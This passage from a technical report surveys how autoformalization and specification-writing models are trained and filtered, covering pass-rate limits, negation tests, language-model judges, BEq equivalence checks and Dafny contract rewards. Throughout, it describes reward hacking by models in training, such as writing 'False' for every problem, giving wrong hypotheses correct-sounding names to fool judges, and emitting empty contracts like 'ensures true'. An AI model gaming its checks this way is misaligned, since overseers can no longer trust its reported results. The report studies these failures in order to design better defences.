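A successful proof shows that the hypotheses contradict one another, and the system then discarded the statement. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the hypotheses are consistent, since a contradiction may exist but be hard to derive. If the prover misses a contradiction, the statement passes the test, and a stronger prover in a later round may find the contradiction and use it to "solve" the problem.

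A developer can show that a statement is not vacuous by asking for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses and checking it in Lean. The statement may still be close to vacuous. If a translator adds the hypothesis that p is even to a theorem about all primes, p = 2 satisfies every hypothesis, but the theorem now applies only to that number.

### Dropping statements with high pass rates

Neither of these tests affects statements that are true, consistent and too easy. For those, developers limit the pass rate. If they drop any statement that the prover proves in more than two of eight attempts, a statement with a true pass rate of 95% has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, so the unfaithful but easy group in the table would disappear.

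However, the rule favours false statements. It keeps a faithful statement with a pass rate of 30% only 55% of the time, but it always keeps a false one because the prover never proves it. Applied to the 1,000 translations on ordinary problems, the rule keeps about 386 of the 700 faithful statements, all 200 false ones and essentially none of the easy ones, which raises the false share from 20% to 34%. Limiting the pass rate thus favours errors that make a problem impossible, whereas selecting for proved statements favours errors that make it easy. A developer who limits the pass rate therefore needs a good negation test, and the Problem 6 result suggests that this test is weakest on the statements that the limit is meant to keep.

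All three tests accept a statement that is true, consistent and moderately hard, even if its meaning differs from that of its source. DeepSeek-Prover also had a language model grade the translations and discarded those with poor grades.

### How Bailey and colleagues built D_3k

Bailey and colleagues combined several of these methods in 2026. They wanted a small, fixed set of hard problems that they could train on for many rounds, and they started from Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of machine-translated statements. The set they ended up with, called D_3k, contains 3,323 statements. They built it in four steps:

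1. They ran Dong and Ma's 7-billion-parameter prover eight times on each statement and removed those with a pass rate above 50%.
2. They ran a somewhat stronger prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview, eight times on each remaining statement and eight times on its negation. They removed a statement if the prover proved its negation even once, or if it proved the statement itself more than twice.
3. They drew a random sample of 5,000 statements from what was left.
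4. They asked GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose language model, to label each of the 5,000 as solvable, unsolvable or unknown, and removed the ones it labelled unsolvable.

The last step removed 1,677 statements, a third of the sample, all of which had survived eight attempts to prove their negation. If GPT-5 mini's labels are roughly right, the negation test had missed many unprovable statements. This is about what one would expect, because a prover with a 5% chance of disproving a false statement in one attempt would fail in all eight attempts 66% of the time, and the limits on pass rate had already raised the share of false statements. Bailey and colleagues give no error rate for the labels, though, so some of the 1,677 may have been provable.

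The prompt for the last step instructs the model to count a problem as solvable if two premises contradict each other, because the problem is then vacuously true. This is logically correct and fits Bailey and colleagues' question of whether a proof exists, but it means that the step keeps vacuous statements by design. The negation test in step 2 cannot remove them either, and no step tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

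The limits on pass rate remove vacuous statements whose contradiction is easy to find, since the provers would prove those nearly every time. Any that remain in D_3k have contradictions that Kimina-Prover-Preview found in at most two of eight attempts. Their number is unknown and may be small. A prover that proves one of them has found a real contradiction, which may have been hard to find, but it hasn't solved the problem the statement came from.

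None of the four steps compares a statement with its informal source. The solve rate on D_3k is a good measure of how many of these Lean statements a prover can prove, but a less reliable measure of how many of the underlying mathematical problems it can solve.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

AlphaProof's developers kept the unfaithful statements among their 80 million translations of about 1 million problems. They reran the autoformalizer on the source problems whenever it improved. For "find all n" problems, they collected plausible answers and supplied them during translation.

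They did put a lot of effort into translation quality. They started with about 2,500 expert translations and had a Gemini model write out the reasoning from each problem to its Lean version, which produced about 7,000 training examples. They then repeatedly generated new translations and kept those that were provably equivalent to an expert's, which brought the total to about 70,000. Producing the 80 million statements took around 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip), more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning run.

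The autoformalizer still made many mistakes. It correctly translated 60% of the Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The single translation submitted for each problem was chosen by a procedure that included majority voting, syntax checks and quick attempts by AlphaProof to prove or disprove the candidates, so the raw translations in the training set were presumably less accurate.

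Hubert and colleagues could tolerate the errors largely because of how AlphaProof chose what to work on. A component called the matchmaker picked a statement for each attempt and decided at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove it or disprove it, with even odds. It chose among statements according to how earlier attempts had gone. Hubert and colleagues list the weights in their supplementary information:

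| Record of the statement | Sampling weight |
|---|---|
| New, attempted fewer than 8 times, or solved only some of the time | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 or more attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

Under these rules, AlphaProof attempts a false translation only until it finds a disproof, which is then added to the training data. It rarely attempts a trivial translation after proving it a dozen times. If 99 of every 100 statements had been proved that often and the other one had full weight, the 99 together would receive about 9% of the attempts. A statement that stays unsolved, whether it is very hard or false but hard to disprove, still gets a tenth of the full weight.

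The matchmaker therefore limits how much the prover trains on statements it has mastered, whereas simply keeping every proved statement does not. The autoformalizer also received no reward for easy translations, so training did not amplify its errors.

AlphaProof can prove vacuous statements but never disprove them. Under this scheme, a vacuous statement with an obvious contradiction soon drops to a weight of 0.001. But if AlphaProof finds the contradiction only sometimes, the statement keeps full weight and counts as an interesting problem, as does any unfaithful statement of medium difficulty. Hubert and colleagues accept this and remark that incorrect translations sometimes make interesting problems.

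AlphaProof's solve rate on benchmarks that people had formalized rose steadily during training, so it could clearly learn from a training set full of errors. But Hubert and colleagues do not compare this run with one that used only accurate translations, so how much the errors hurt its performance is unknown.

### Variants written at test time

When ordinary search failed, AlphaProof trained on variants of the problem, which a Gemini model wrote, guided by 791 pairs of problems and variants. These included simplifications, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. A separate program added more by systematically changing the hypotheses or the goal. Further variants were then generated from promising ones, such as those whose text closely resembled the original, for up to 15 rounds.

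A variant only had to be valid Lean, so AlphaProof would try to prove or disprove it even if it was false, trivial or useless. As with the autoformalizer, the model that wrote the variants was not rewarded when AlphaProof proved them. Only a proof of the original problem counted as success, so a bad variant could waste compute but could not inflate the score.

The score did depend on a faithful statement of the original problem, so experts formalized the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand. They could not formalize one combinatorics problem during the first day. In a side experiment, the autoformalizer correctly translated three of the problems, which happened to be the three that AlphaProof went on to prove. Each of those proofs took two to three days of training on variants.

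The solve rate rose with training on variants, from 43.7% to 58.3% on the collection of past Olympiad problems and from 39.4% to 56.1% on held-out Putnam problems. The lower figures come from 12 TPU hours of search per problem and the higher ones from 500 TPU days, a thousand times as much compute, so some of the gain may come from the extra compute rather than the variants.

### Choosing statements by pass rate in 2026

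*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a much smaller open-source prover modelled on AlphaProof. It trains on 96,967 statements from NuminaMath-LEAN, an existing collection of formalized problems. After a set number of attempts, its own matchmaker gives less weight to statements that the prover has proved several times in a row or has never proved.

Kripner and Straka's matchmaker also gives less weight to any statement the prover has proved with a single tactic, a rule that AlphaProof did not have. They reason that no shorter proof exists, so the prover has nothing left to improve. The rule takes effect after one such proof rather than a run of successes. It also works as a test for triviality, like the one-tactic tests in the previous section, and has the same weakness when the source really is that easy.

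Bailey and colleagues also select statements by pass rate during training, so their prover learns only from those it proves in at most half of its attempts. Both systems direct training towards statements near the limit of the prover's ability, which keeps trivial translations from dominating. Neither rule can distinguish a faithful statement from an unfaithful one with the same pass rate. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem. However, Kripner and Straka did not have the compute to test how much the matchmaker's rules contributed.

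## Checking a formal statement against its informal source

Pass rates, disproofs and contradictory hypotheses provide information only about the Lean text, so they cannot show that a translation is faithful. To check faithfulness, developers usually give a language model the Lean text and its source and ask whether they match. Researchers call this a consistency check and the model a judge.

### A reward for matching the source

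Huang and colleagues turned the consistency check into a training reward in their method, FormaRL. The autoformalizer writes four translations of each informal problem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A translation earns 1 if it compiles in Lean and the judge accepts it, and 0 otherwise. The update then raises the probability of translations that scored above their group's average.

The method doesn't use a prover, so easy statements have no direct advantage over hard ones. It also doesn't need expert translations. Huang and colleagues used only the informal text of 859 problems, 488 from miniF2F and 371 from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. Their conventional baseline was trained on 25,200 pairs of informal and formal statements.

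Training raised the translation accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose coding model, from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet with one attempt per problem. ProofNet's informal problems were in the training set, so a test on 1,000 problems from other textbooks is more informative. On that test, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 9.6%, compared with 7.5% for the conventional baseline. A translation counted as accurate if it compiled and another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted it, so all these figures depend on how reliable that model's judgement is.

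### Removing half of the reward

Huang and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two checks, including the compilation-only run mentioned earlier, and tested them on ProofNet:

| Reward in training | Compiles | Judged consistent | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation only | 100% | 0% | The same irrelevant statement for every problem |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | Informal text copied from the problem |
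| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% | Lean statements on the right subject |

Neither of the first two models produced a single translation that passed both checks. One of the test problems says that a holomorphic function (one that is differentiable in the complex sense) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model that trained on compilation alone answered with

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
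```

`False` has no proof, so a provability reward would be zero for it. A compilation reward is the same for `False`, `True` and a faithful translation. The statement's name mentions the real part, although the problem is about the imaginary part, presumably because the model had converged on this one statement for every problem.

In the judge-only run, the judge was instructed to reject any formal statement that was empty or oddly formatted. It still accepted about three quarters of the outputs, though almost none of the outputs were valid Lean.

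The example for the full reward is more worrying, because it looks like a translation. Shortened and tidied, its hypotheses are:

```lean
(h_f_holomorphic : ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ ...)
(h_im_constant : ∀ z w : ℂ, f z = f w → (f z).im = (f w).im)
```

The first hypothesis is that every set of complex numbers is open. A single-point set is not open, so the hypothesis is false and the theorem is vacuous. The second should make the imaginary part of `f` constant, but it only requires equal values of `f` to have equal imaginary parts, which is true of every function. Huang and colleagues list this as a typical case but do not give the judge's verdict on it. The hypotheses' names match the source perfectly, so a judge that relied on them would accept the statement.

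### How often judges are wrong

Two numbers describe a judge. Recall is the share of faithful translations that it accepts, and specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Huang and colleagues measured both for three models:

| Judge | miniF2F recall | miniF2F specificity | ProofNet recall | ProofNet specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.29% | 92.22% | 78.59% | 79.68% |
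| DeepSeek-V3 (used in training) | 88.52% | 98.57% | 76.82% | 93.53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.22% | 97.95% | 72.51% | 90.84% |

To measure recall, they showed the judge the benchmarks' own formal statements and counted every rejection as a mistake. Some of those rejections were probably correct. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check the same two benchmarks and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's.

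For specificity, they had a language model damage correct statements on purpose by adding, removing or changing a condition or conclusion. Such damage may be easier to spot than the mistakes translators make by accident. The expert labels that Chen and colleagues collected, a set of 859 items called ConsistencyCheck, allow a comparison. They report accuracy, precision (the share of accepted statements that are faithful) and recall for seven judges, and these three figures together determine specificity:

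| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 82.9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 79.0% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 75% |
| CriticLean-14B | 79.1% | 87.3% | 66% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.8% | 96.9% | 63% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 77.2% | 93.3% | 51% |
| QwQ | 77.9% | 95.4% | 49% |

CriticLean's figures imply that about 378 of every 1,000 items were unfaithful and that it accepted 130 of them. The Gemini value is the least certain because its figures imply a different proportion of unfaithful items than the other judges' figures do.

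Most of these specificities are far below the 80% to 99% that Huang and colleagues found with planted errors. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that tests with planted errors overstate a judge's specificity. Gemini-2.5-Pro has the highest accuracy in the table but accepts more than a third of the unfaithful statements. For a training reward, specificity matters more than accuracy, because each false acceptance rewards the writer for an error.

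### Eight tries at one problem

Developers often sample several translations and keep any that the judge accepts. Suppose all eight translations of a problem are wrong, and the judge rejects each with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all eight is $q^8$. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this gives

$$0.9222^8 \approx 52.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7968^8 \approx 16.3\%$$

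on miniF2F and ProofNet. Huang and colleagues report the same figures for eight samples. On ProofNet, then, a wrong translation would get through about 84% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 does better, but its ProofNet figure still falls from 93.53% to about 59%. With CriticLean's calculated 66%, the chance of rejecting all eight is only about 3%.

Because of this, when Huang and colleagues tested their models, they took the first translation that compiled and had the judge check only that one. They did not use the judge to pick among samples.

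Independence is a strong assumption because the eight translations come from one model and often repeat the same misreading, and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose the judge always catches wrong translations for 80% of problems and never catches them for the other 20%. Its specificity is 80%, but it rejects all eight wrong translations for 80% of problems, whereas independence would predict 17%. When errors repeat in this way, allowing several tries is less dangerous than the formula suggests, but there are some problems for which the judge catches no wrong translations.

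### A writer that learns what the judge misses

When the writer is trained on translations that the judge accepts, the mix of errors it makes can change. In an invented example, the judge accepts 1% of errors of a common kind and 80% of errors of a rare kind. At first, only 2% of errors are of the rare kind, so the judge's specificity is 97.4%. Of 10,000 wrong translations, it accepts 98 with the common kind of error and 160 with the rare kind. The developer then retrains the writer on the accepted translations, and the rare kind makes up 62% of the errors among them. If the writer's new errors have the same mix, the judge's specificity drops to 50% after one round, although the judge itself has not changed. The same mechanism favoured trivial statements under a provability reward.

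The judge's mistakes do more harm on hard problems. If all four translations of a problem are wrong and the judge accepts one, only that translation scores above the group's average. FormaRL then makes the model more likely to repeat that error, and the group contains no faithful translation to offset the effect.

Huang and colleagues found no sign that training had widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that of human reviewers. They reviewed 100 outputs by hand from each of two autoformalizers, their own FormaRL and the earlier RAutoformalizer. Among translations that compiled, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted 50.4% of FormaRL's and the reviewers accepted 38.8%. For RAutoformalizer, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge accepted too many translations from both, by about 12 percentage points.

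This is only partly reassuring, because FormaRL trained against DeepSeek-V3, and a writer that had learned DeepSeek-V3's weaknesses might not fool Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 score a second FormaRL model, built on DeepSeek-Math-7B. On the unfamiliar textbooks, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 5.4% of that model's translations and 5.1% of RAutoformalizer's, a difference of three problems in a thousand. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 8.6% and 6.2%, respectively. A model that had learned to fool DeepSeek-V3 should have scored best with DeepSeek-V3, so these results count against exploitation. The small difference under DeepSeek-V3 also makes the improvement on new material look small.

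The training also produced only about 10,300 outputs (three passes over 859 problems, with four translations each), which gave the writer few chances to find rare weaknesses.

A weaker judge changed what the writer learned. When Huang and colleagues trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, 28.5% of first attempts on the new textbooks compiled, compared with 18.6% with DeepSeek-V3. But the share of compiling translations that passed the final check fell from 52% to 41%, even though the same model supplied the reward and did the final check.

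### Judges against expert labels in 2026

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule on statements from four university textbooks. A translation passes if it compiles and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each rate it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three reviewers who did not see these grades scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a separate system. The rule matched the majority of reviewers on 54 of the 59 (91.5%, with a 95% interval from 81.6% to 96.3%).

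The checker's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. Reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances but only 10 of 13 rejections, or 4 of 7 when translations that failed to compile are excluded. This is the better kind of error for a training reward, because giving no reward to a faithful translation does less harm than giving full reward to an unfaithful one.

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), an earlier study of the same pair of judges, had an expert review 138 accepted translations. The expert gave exactly the same score as the judges in 83.3% of cases. However, the expert could see the judges' scores and reviewed no rejected translations, so the blinded test is much better evidence.

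The second judge adds less protection than an independent one would. Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5-Pro also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. They warn that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors. Multiplying the two judges' error rates would therefore underestimate how often both wrongly accept the same output.

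A judge can also be made stricter by having it work through the source piece by piece. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a judge that copies out the source's conditions and conclusions as separate items, compares each with the Lean text, and then looks for missing or added conditions. It votes to reject a translation if it finds one serious mismatch. The judge runs three times, and the translation is rejected if two of the votes are against it. The judge's prompt was still changing when its agreement with human labels was measured, so the agreement rates may be too high. An earlier judge of this kind, LeanScorer, agreed with the reviewers on 45 of the 59 Aristotle translations, nine fewer than the two-judge rule. Most of the disagreements were over faithful translations that LeanScorer rejected.

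*ProofPatch* tested a single judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on a much larger set of 1,487 labelled statements. The judge was right 84.5% of the time and caught 87.2% of the unfaithful statements. The counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 114 of the 579 faithful ones. It did much worse on graduate-level material, where it flagged 78 of 143 statements as unfaithful and only 40 of them were.

The mechanical tests for counterexamples and contradictions added little. The judge had already flagged 40 of the 47 statements they caught. Letting the tests overrule the judge changed its verdicts on the other seven and improved five of them. Human annotators had labeled the remaining two statements faithful, although both are false at n = 0.

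Experts disagree about such cases as well. One source statement in the *Beyond Compilation* set is that a nonempty set of real square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The author evidently meant invertible matrices, but the Lean translation omits this condition. Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis, which makes the theorem false. GPT-5.2 graded the translation 6 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded it 10. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

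### Translating back

Some developers first have a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary prose, then have the same model or another compare that prose with the source. Like a direct consistency check, this needs no reference translation. The judge also doesn't have to read Lean, so a missing condition or a changed conclusion is easier to notice.

The weak point of this check is the translation back into prose, which can hide a flaw in the formal statement. The earlier theorem `diff_nonneg` is trivial only because of how Lean subtracts natural numbers. A back-translator would naturally write "a² + b² − 2ab is never negative for natural numbers a and b", which has the same meaning as the source. The flaw comes from Lean's definition of the minus sign, which doesn't appear in the prose.

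A back-translator can also hide an error in a formal statement by translating what was intended instead of what was written. The vacuous theorem about holomorphic functions has hypotheses named `h_f_holomorphic` and `h_im_constant`, and a translation based on those names would match the source perfectly. An autoformalizer in training could therefore earn the reward by giving incorrect hypotheses the names of correct ones. Huang and colleagues remove comments before their judge reads a statement, and replacing the names with neutral ones would be a sensible further step.

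There is little evidence on how well this method agrees with human judgment. *SemantEq* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yousefzadeh and Cao that found a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review on miniF2F.

### Proving equivalence to a reference

If an expert has already translated the problem, Lean can compare a new statement with that translation. The usual test, bidirectional extended definitional equivalence (BEq), tries to prove each statement from the other and passes only if both proofs succeed.

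Without further restrictions, the test would count any two theorems as equivalent, even `odd_sq` and 2 + 2 = 4, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the other theorem directly. BEq therefore allows only a limited set of proof methods. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows a single tactic, `exact?`, which searches for one known result that closes the goal, and requires the finished proof to use the assumed statement.

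The test catches most of the degenerate translations in this report. `odd_sq_weak` follows from `odd_sq`, but does not imply it. A vacuous translation does not imply the reference either, because it gives no information about the cases the reference covers. Lean's conventions cannot hide an error either, since Lean itself does the reasoning.

Judged against human labels, BEq rarely accepts a wrong translation but rejects many correct ones. According to *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), 57 of the 58 miniF2F translations that BEq accepted were correct, but it accepted only 57 of the 122 correct ones. On ProofNet it accepted 8 translations, all correct, and missed 41 other correct ones. It misses correct translations because its restricted proof search often cannot prove two different ways of writing the same mathematics equivalent.

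More search helps somewhat. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) tried several proof strategies instead of `exact?` alone and raised recall from 30.9% to 48.3% on a set of labelled ProofNet translations. Zhang and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations that their two judges had accepted for the same source. BEq certified all 46 pairs written the same way but only 67 of the 137 written differently. `exact?` found 105 of the 113 certificates, and a 20-billion-parameter language model found the other 8.

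Wu and colleagues used BEq as a reward for reinforcement learning on about 5,800 problems with reference translations. Over 450 training steps, the average reward of their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.232 to 0.347, and its average BEq score on three benchmarks rose from 25.8% to 30.3%. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 40.5% on FormalMATH-Lite, which resembles its training data, 26.7% on ProverBench, and only 6.9% on CombiBench's combinatorics problems. BEq misses many correct translations, so the true accuracies are presumably higher.

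BEq is a hard reward to game, but a correct translation can easily earn 0, the same as nonsense, because `exact?` cannot connect it to the reference. The model therefore learns to imitate how the references are written, including their mistakes. If a reference is wrong, a translation with the same mistake earns 1 and a faithful one earns 0. Wu and colleagues trained on miniF2F and ProofNet, among other collections, and both contain many wrong references if the experts who worked with Chen and colleagues are right.

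Wu and colleagues also had their model and an older one, Kimina-Autoformalizer, translate the same 10,000 problems. A prover then proved 4,940 of their model's statements and 4,549 of the older model's. They take this as a sign of better translation, but a model that made the problems easier would also have more of its statements proved.

### Checking while writing

ReForm, an autoformalizer built by Chen and colleagues, checks its translation as it writes. In one continuous output, the model writes a Lean statement, critiques how well it matches the source, and revises it, repeating the last two steps until it finds nothing wrong. Once trained, the model does this without a reference or an outside judge.

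Training needs two judge models. CriticLean-14B checks whether the final statement matches the source, and the model being trained gets a reward of 1 if the statement both matches and compiles. Qwen3-235B-A22B checks each critique, and the model gets a reward of 1 for each accurate one. Without this second reward, the model could learn to write critiques that approve everything.

Paying for critiques creates a new temptation, which is to write more of them. Chen and colleagues limit it by capping the total that each step can collect from later rewards:

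$$G_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1},\; r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and are not discounted. Without the cap, the first step of an output with three accurate critiques and a wrong final statement gets a return of 3, while the first step of an output with one accurate critique and a correct final statement gets only 2. With the cap, both first steps get 1. The final statements still get 0 and 1 respectively, so the only remaining difference favours the correct translation.

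Removing the cap lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 57.3% to 48.9% on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. Removing the reward for critiques lowered the score to 52.1% but made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet. A model that trained on the same data but wrote its translation in one pass reached 40.8%.

Human reviewers accepted 86.1% of ReForm's final statements on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the 87.7% and 65.6% that Qwen3-235B-A22B accepted. Even with similar acceptance rates, however, the reviewers and the model could still have disagreed on individual statements.

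A model that checks its own formal statements can still fail when it misreads the problem, because it may misread it the same way when writing the critique. If the training judges share the misreading, the model receives both rewards. Chen and colleagues rescored their results with CriticLean to show that the gains did not depend on one judge, but this was not an independent check, because CriticLean had supplied the reward for the final statement. Under CriticLean, the smaller ReForm model's lead over its closest competitor grew from 14.8 to 18.0 points, as one would expect if training had fitted it to CriticLean's judgments. The larger model's lead shrank from 22.6 to 16.7 points, which does not fit that explanation, and the human review is better evidence than either comparison.

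### When the writer is better than its judge

A judge with fixed error rates becomes less useful as the writer improves. Let $e$ be the share of the writer's compiling translations that are unfaithful, $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are deserved is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

Zhang and colleagues calculate how many of a judge's rejections are correct if it accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones. The share is 79% when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but falls to 8% when only 1% are.

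Something similar happened with two models newer than the judge, GPT-5.2. It accepted translations of 83% of the textbook statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own one-shot translations. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only 4 of them. Both reviewers are language models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was judging its own translations. On an earlier set with human labels, the review had missed about one error in six. Even so, most of the rejections were probably wrong.

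In nine cases, the judge, GPT-5.2, gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent, so this part of its inconsistency does not depend on any reviewer's opinion. Training a model to write formal statements using those grades would teach it to favor the notation that GPT-5.2 grades higher.

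## Empty specifications when a model writes the contract for a program

Developers can check a formal statement about a program by running the program and comparing the results with the statement, so they don't have to rely on a judge's opinion. They need some such check because a verifier will accept a statement that has no content.

In Dafny, and in Verus, which adds verification to the Rust language, a programmer gives each function a contract, also called its specification. A precondition, written after `requires`, limits the inputs. A postcondition, written after `ensures`, describes the output. The verifier then tries to prove that every allowed input leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition. Here is a contract for the larger of two integers:

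```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Both conditions are necessary. The first alone would allow the answer 100 for the inputs 3 and 5, and the second alone would allow 3.

A model that has to supply a contract for the same code could write either of these instead:

```dafny
method MaxTrue(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
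  ensures true
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}

method MaxFalse(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  requires false
  ensures m == a + b + 7
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Both verify. Every output satisfies `true`. `requires false` allows no inputs, so the contract holds vacuously, even with an absurd postcondition.

Empty contracts cause problems when other code calls these functions. A verifier checks the calling code against the function's contract and ignores the function's body, so it can prove nothing about `m` in code that calls `MaxTrue`. An empty contract on one function can therefore stop another from verifying, though this problem doesn't arise in a program with a single function.

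### Why an empty contract can outscore a real attempt

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FormaRL, trained models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. They removed the contracts and loop invariants from each program and had the model write new ones. A loop invariant is a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, and the verifier often needs one to complete a proof. An output gets a reward of 0.05 if it contains usable code, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. The last 0.50 depends on tests. An output that fails one stage gets nothing from later ones.

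A meaningful contract that fails to verify therefore earns 0.20, while `ensures true` earns 0.50 even if it fails every test. Verification failures are common. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's annotations verified only about 5% of the time on a benchmark of contest programs.

Like FormaRL, SpecRL compares each output's reward with its group's average. It samples eight outputs per program and measures the difference in standard deviations. If seven outputs are meaningful contracts that fail to verify and the eighth is `ensures true`, the average reward is 0.2375, and the empty contract's reward is 2.65 standard deviations above it. The update would make the model more likely to write empty contracts and less likely to write any of the seven meaningful ones.

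Huang and colleagues give a reward of 0 to outputs with empty annotations such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. In the example, the average reward falls to 0.175 and the empty contract scores 2.65 standard deviations below it, so the update now favours the real attempts. They also give 0 to outputs that change the program or add an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proof.

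The rule works only on contracts that it identifies as empty. If it missed `ensures m == m`, that contract would still receive 0.50. The experiments don't include a run without the rule, so they don't show how often the model would have ended up writing empty contracts.

### Counting the wrong outputs that a contract rejects

The tests for the last 0.50 consist of wrong answers. A language model proposes inputs, the pipeline runs the program to get the correct outputs, and the language model suggests plausible wrong ones. A contract rejects a wrong output if the input satisfies the precondition and the output violates the postcondition. The tests don't need to include correct outputs, because a verified contract must accept everything the program returns.

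The reward for a verified contract is

$$r = 0.50 + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tested}}.$$

For example, `Max` could have four tests that each pair two inputs with a wrong output. Three tests use the inputs 3 and 5, with the wrong outputs 3, 8 (their sum) and 100. The fourth uses −2 and −7, with the wrong output 0.

| Contract | Wrong outputs rejected | Score | Reward |
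|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | None | 0/4 | 0 (0.50 without the rule) |
| `requires false` | None | 0/4 | 0 (0.50 without the rule) |
| `m >= a && m >= b` | 3 | 1/4 | 0.625 |
| `m == a \|\| m == b` | 8, 100, 0 | 3/4 | 0.875 |
| Both conditions, but only for inputs of at least 0 | 3, 8, 100 | 3/4 | 0.875 |
| Both conditions | All four | 4/4 | 1 |

The fifth contract has the right postcondition but an unnecessary precondition, so it leaves negative inputs unconstrained and accepts the wrong answer 0.

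The tests would be a poor reward without verification, because `ensures false` rejects every output, correct or wrong. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the model's contracts verified less often than before reinforcement learning. When they removed the test reward instead, the share rejected fell to 19.1%.

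With the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's verification rate on the contest programs rose from about 5% to 10.4%, though most of its contracts still failed. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, but this figure is hard to interpret because contracts that do not verify evidently count towards it. On a stricter test, Dafny could prove that the new contract implied the benchmark's own for 5.9% of outputs after training, up from 2.9%.

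Huang and colleagues also compared their reward with one that gives full marks to any contract that provably implies the reference contract. In one program, a function searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference contract requires a match to exist whenever the function returns true, but allows the function to return false every time. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained against references added a condition about the first item on the list, and its contract rejected five. That contract already implied the reference, so the model could not earn a higher reward by strengthening it. SpecRL's contract required the function to return true exactly when the name was in the list, and it rejected all eight.

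A perfect score doesn't prove that a contract is complete, since each program has only about a dozen tests. SpecRL also assumes the program is correct, so if the program has a bug, the best-scoring contract describes the bug.

### Specifications from a problem description

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, avoid that dependence on an existing program. Their models receive a programming problem in prose, with its input constraints and some test cases, and write a specification in Lean. The correct outputs come from a reference solution that the models do not see.

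Lean cannot run every mathematical statement, so each specification contains two versions of the postcondition. The declarative version is an ordinary mathematical condition, and the executable version is a function that returns true or false for a given input and output. The tests check that the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones, and that the executable postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. A precondition equivalent to `requires false` fails on the first valid input, and a postcondition equivalent to `ensures true` fails on the first incorrect output.

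The tests never run the declarative version, so a model could pair a good executable postcondition with an empty declarative one. A proof that the two agree would rule this out, but Wang and colleagues did not require one during training and relied on language-model judges instead. They later proved agreement for 99.2% of the accepted outputs, so the lack of a required proof seldom mattered.

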